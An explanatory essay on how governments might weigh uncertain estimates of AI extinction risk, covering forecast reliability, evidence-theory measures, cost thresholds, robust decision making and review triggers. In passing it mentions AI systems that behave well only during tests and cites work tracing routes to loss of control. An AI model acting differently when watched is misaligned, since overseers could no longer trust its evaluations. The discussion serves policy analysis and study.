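In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at about 3%. A government has to decide how much to spend on prevention before it can find out which estimate is closer. People disagree about how it should use such numbers, and some think it should ignore them.

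### Whether probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a democratic government has to justify limits on people's freedom with reasons the public can examine. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, the people who lose by this can ask why, and a 3% forecast of extinction is a poor answer unless the forecasters can explain the number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic research, or to companies using them.

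A forecaster could try to justify an estimate from past cases. This works for car insurance, where an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

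Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to reliably estimate the chance of an extreme outcome. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives an example based on records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the pattern held over a thousandfold range of deaths, and the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million. A very slight downward curve in the pattern would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

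Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so nobody can do the same for AI.

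Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has to rely on personal judgment and a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such a record is almost no help in telling whether someone exaggerates very small risks. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 1% forecast for a one-in-a-million event will almost always score 0.01², or 0.0001. A 50% forecast on an ordinary question scores 0.25, which is 2,500 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never goes below 1%. The better forecaster would need about a trillion scored forecasts to be 95% sure of having the better score.

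They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting, and then spend their time with others who worry. The logarithmic score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the upper end of their range.

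This point about scoring is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% will expect the best score from reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it is also the right probability to use for a bet, for the same reason as in the example of the 2,000 planets.

Defenders of these forecasts share Carlsmith's view that words communicate even less than numbers. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but one reader might take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand and another might take it to mean one in a billion.

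Stating probabilities as numbers also makes contradictions easier to notice. Suppose an official puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut off the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict one another, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if she had said only that the risk was "negligible", that the attack was "unlikely" and that it would make her "more worried".

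Another defence is that changes in a forecast are informative even if its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Published commentary, meanwhile, ranged from warnings to denials. But these forecasters could watch an army gather at a border, and they had an answer within three months. A rise in the estimated risk of extinction from AI, by contrast, could reflect new evidence or only a change of mood, and it may be impossible to tell which.

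### Whether uncertainty favours caution

The most common objection to the 2024 essay is that uncertainty can also be a reason to restrict AI development. The essay argued that restrictions were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader asked what justified that confidence if nobody can estimate the risk, and added that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the general mistake of arguing that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen.

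Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite make this mistake. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case, not that the risk is low, so they discuss why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it. People can reasonably reject that burden of proof here, since a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on others without asking them. The claim that restrictions would make things worse is also a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as the 3% does.

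Ignorance doesn't justify a high estimate either. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption within fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are too uncertain to be informative and more likely to confuse people than to help them.

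A second reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much a policy would change it. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Astronomers can at least estimate what the risk would be if people did nothing. For AI, it is hard to say what "doing nothing" means, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

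In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a broader position. They call AI transformative but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They favour many kinds of defence and say that resilience, the most neglected, has to become central. People can build resilience without agreeing on the probability of extinction. For example, a hospital that can keep working without its computers is better off whether an AI, a criminal or a faulty update has disabled them.

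Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself, to give people an early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote.

Resilience is most useful against damage that people can recover from. It helps less with extinction or a permanent loss of control, the outcomes whose probabilities are disputed.

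Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They trace possible routes from a first failure to a permanent outcome and ask which safeguard would have to fail at each stage. An official could use this to decide where to add a safeguard, but deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how likely the route is.

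### Belief and Plausibility

An official could ask experts for more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two measures from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

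Lohn explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. How likely is it to land on a star?

- One face in six certainly has a star, so your Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- Two faces certainly have no star, but the other four might, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so if you had to give a probability you might say 1/3, or 33%.

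The roll of the die is random, and knowing more about its faces wouldn't change that. But the gap between 17% and 67% comes entirely from ignorance. If you turned the die over and looked, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes also comes from ignorance rather than randomness.

In ordinary probability, 80% confidence that something is true means 20% confidence that it is false, but Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to 100%. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, your Belief in that person's guilt is 80% and your Belief in their innocence is zero. An unreliable witness might still be right, so the other 20% isn't evidence either way.

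Lohn represents an expert's view with a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N the certainty that there won't be one, and I the expert's ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The next table compares it with the triplets of two experts who both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%.

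| | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| First expert | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is like a roll of a die with a known number of bad faces. The second has almost no evidence either way, and the little there is favors no catastrophe by three to one. Suppose both now find that a small piece of the evidence against catastrophe, worth 0.002, is mistaken. The first expert's probability rises from 25% to 25.05%, while the second's doubles to 50% because N, the evidence against catastrophe, falls from 0.003 to 0.001. An official who heard only "25%" from each would not know that the second estimate was so unstable.

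The method could also show what people disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was about 250 times the sceptics'. Lohn shows that both groups could, mathematically, have had the same Belief in catastrophe. With a triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] the probability is 0.1%, and with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] it is 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe. Nobody knows whether this is true, because the institute didn't ask either group how strong the evidence was for and against catastrophe. The reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs differed as well. Lohn therefore proposes asking every expert to rate the evidence on each side in addition to giving a probability.

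### Limits of Belief and Plausibility

Converting a triplet to a probability depends on a convention. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out and compares only C with N. Another splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. That would give the die a 42% chance of landing on a star and raise the second expert's probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 50%.

Combining several experts' estimates involves more choices. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%.

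If the 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly conflict. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which two popular rules treat differently. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% but raises Plausibility to 32%.

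The analyst might instead think that experts on this subject are only 30% reliable, and shift 70% of each expert's stated confidence to "don't know". If the experts have all read the same articles, their views aren't independent evidence, so the analyst should look for a compromise between them, for example by logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging.

| How the analyst treats the two experts | Belief | Plausibility |
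|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is evidence against, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is evidence against, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Each is 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each is 30% reliable, Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
| Each is 30% reliable, logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

All six rows start from the same two numbers. The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats the two figures as independent evidence against catastrophe. AI experts mostly read the same research and talk to one another, so the assumption of independence will often be wrong.

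Lohn admits that some combinations give paradoxical results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the first AI catastrophe will be a cyberattack and 1% certain that it will be a pandemic. Another is 99% certain that it will be a war and 1% certain that it will be a pandemic. A pandemic is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule assigns it a probability of 100%, although both thought it very unlikely.

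The inputs are also still guesses. Lohn describes probability and the two alternatives as attempts to quantify the unknowable, and notes that forecasters have had much more practice with probabilities. He mainly claims that the new measures communicate uncertainty better, and for that purpose the two extra questions seem worth asking even if nobody does the mathematics.

Basing a decision on the answers is harder. An official would take hardly any precautions if they acted on the second expert's Belief of 0.1%, but nearly all of them if they acted on the Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn expects that high Plausibility could lead to more aggressive policy. But the Plausibility is high because the expert knows so little, and it would also be high for any danger that nobody has studied. To choose between precautions, the official also has to consider what they cost and how much they would achieve.

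### When a fragile estimate matters

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would halve the risk of a disaster that causes a loss of 100. If the probability of disaster is p, the precaution prevents an expected loss of ½ × p × 100, or 50p. It is worth buying if 50p is greater than 1, which means if p is above 2%. In general,

threshold = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

The two estimates from the tournament fall on opposite sides of 2%, so the disagreement matters here. The table shows what happens if the loss is smaller or larger.

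| Loss | Threshold | Expected saving if the risk is 0.38% | Expected saving if the risk is 3% | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.019 | 0.15 | No on both estimates |
| 100 | 2% | 0.19 | 1.5 | Only if the risk is 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 19 | 150 | Yes on both estimates |

If the loss is 10,000, the superforecasters and the experts make the same recommendation even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. A fragile estimate affects the decision only if the range of reasonable estimates includes the threshold.

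This also shows when more research on the probability is worth paying for. Suppose an official gives 0.38% and 3% an equal chance of being right. The average is 1.69%, so with a loss of 100 she should not buy the precaution. If she could learn from a study which estimate was right, she would buy it in the 3% case and gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. That case has a 50% chance, so the study is worth 0.25 to her. With a loss of 10,000 the study is worth nothing, because she would buy the precaution whatever the result.

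The example assumes that everyone knows the precaution halves the risk, but a precaution's effect is often harder to estimate than the risk. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by half, perhaps because it drives research to countries with weaker rules. On average it removes only 10% of the risk. With a loss of 10,000, the threshold rises from 0.02% to 0.1%, and the law is still justified on both estimates. But if the two effects are equally likely, the average benefit is zero and no estimate of the risk, however high, can justify the law. When the stakes are very large, people trying to settle an argument about a policy should spend less time on the size of the risk and more on whether the policy would reduce it.

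Extremely large losses cause a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because the reward would be infinite. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. Any precaution with the slightest chance of working then passes the test, even if it conflicts with another that also passes. Slowing AI might prevent extinction by giving researchers time to make it safe, but speeding it up might do so by curing a future pandemic. Both would pass the test when compared with doing nothing.

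An ordinary probability estimate can help less when the threshold for acting is lower. If a precaution would be worthwhile against a one-in-a-million risk, the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed will usually matter more than the estimate itself.

### Testing a plan against many futures

The threshold formula has only four quantities. Real plans depend on many more, and people may disagree about all of them. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

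1. Officials, analysts and the people affected agree on their goals, the plans to compare, and the things they can't predict.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, compare the cost of each change with the failures it prevents, and repeat the process until the officials are satisfied.

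RAND used this method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it didn't account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency carried out its projects. The agency counted the plan as a failure if total costs, including the cost of shortages, were at least 20% above the original estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 cases.

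That doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the cases to cover a range of assumptions, not in proportion to how likely each one was. The more useful result was that costs rose too far only if three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imports more than expected.

RAND then tested a plan that started with the same projects but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and added more projects if the gap passed a set limit. Failures dropped from 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version with more recycling and water stored for dry years, which reduced failures to 25. Even local people who doubted climate change supported the plan, since they didn't have to accept a forecast of it.

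The method can also reveal that a conclusion depends on one hidden assumption. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew the federal terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 quantities and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay for none. At almost any other level of compensation, renewing the programme saved money, and Congress renewed it.

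For AI, the second step is the hardest. The water agency's model could rely on what hydrologists know about rain and aquifers. Analysts could run an economic model of AI research with every elasticity from zero to 2.58 and every r from 0.83 to 1.9 to learn which policies work across that range. But if the model leaves something out, such as AI systems that behave well only during tests, all of its thousands of runs will leave it out too. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) favours using several different models, which should help if they don't all leave out the same thing.

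The analyst also has to decide which futures to include. A plan that works in every future one analyst considers plausible may fail in one that a more worried analyst would have added. The method therefore still requires rough judgments about probability, because the analyst has to decide whether each future is likely enough to test, even without giving it a precise number.

### Planning with triggers

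Sarma and colleagues, who want officials to treat AGI forecasts as planning scenarios, apply similar ideas without a computer model. They separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on one:

| Policy | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Hiring technical experts into government | On any timeline |
| Building the ability to test AI systems and track trends | On any timeline |
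| Setting up forums for international coordination | On any timeline |
| Imposing strict safety requirements soon | If AGI is near |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before responding | If AGI is distant |

Governments can start on the first three immediately. For the others, officials should state which timeline they are assuming and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers, either of which would mean revising plans that assume AGI is distant: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

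In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its options open, rather than on winning a race to AGI or slowing it down.

A trigger in this sense starts a review rather than an automatic response. Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would commit a government to a particular action. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI has passed it. This is a realistic view of how governments behave, but a plan that only requires a review has a weakness, because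 officials can review the evidence and do nothing, as they did with the earlier milestones.

Triggers may also come too late. Chan and colleagues reported that the share of Anthropic's research that AI did on its own rose from 1% to 26% in five months. An official who checked once a year could see 1% at one review and well over half at the next. Sarma and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring of several indicators, and they think AI companies should track the automation of their own research in a standard format.

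Faster monitoring doesn't shorten the time a government needs to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and a safety agency takes two years to set up. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow 64-fold in that time. The government would therefore have to start setting up the agency at a horizon of 2.6 hours, which AI had already passed by late 2025. Triggers that low would also produce many false alarms. Similarly, a government can wait for unemployment to rise before paying out more in benefits, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the system that pays them.

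*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the power and resources to act early and then expand what they are doing as conditions change. Preparing in advance in this way would shorten the response, but a small example shows that it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose strict safeguards cost 4 and would reduce the damage from a dangerous AI system from 20 to 5. A government could impose them now. It could also spend 1 on preparations and the other 3 only if a warning appears. Or it could wait, in which case it would be too late to impose them after a warning. The table gives the total of costs and damage:

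| | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous, with a warning | AI is dangerous, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Prepare, then act on a warning | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Preparing loses only 1 more than waiting if no warning comes, and 11 less if one does. Compared with acting now, preparing loses 3 less if AI is harmless but 12 more if the danger arrives without a warning. So preparing is better than acting now only if harmless AI is more than four times as likely as danger without a warning. The government still has to judge probabilities, but only whether that ratio is above or below four.

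The example may also understate the downsides of safeguards. Sarma and colleagues list several ways badly designed rules could do harm. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Limits on open models could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and other restrictions could stop people from using AI to defend computer networks. Rules may also discourage useful research, and nobody can count the lost discoveries. These downsides are spread out and slow to appear, so officials can easily underweight them compared with a vivid catastrophe. If people ignore them, they can use the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much to justify almost any amount of spending.

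If these hidden costs raised the price of the safeguards from 4 to 10 and preparation still cost 1, acting now would cost 10 if AI is harmless and 15 if it is dangerous. Compared with acting now, preparing first would save 9 if AI is harmless and cost only 6 more if danger came without a warning. Preparing first would then be the better choice whenever harmless AI was at least two-thirds as likely as danger without a warning, instead of at least four times as likely.
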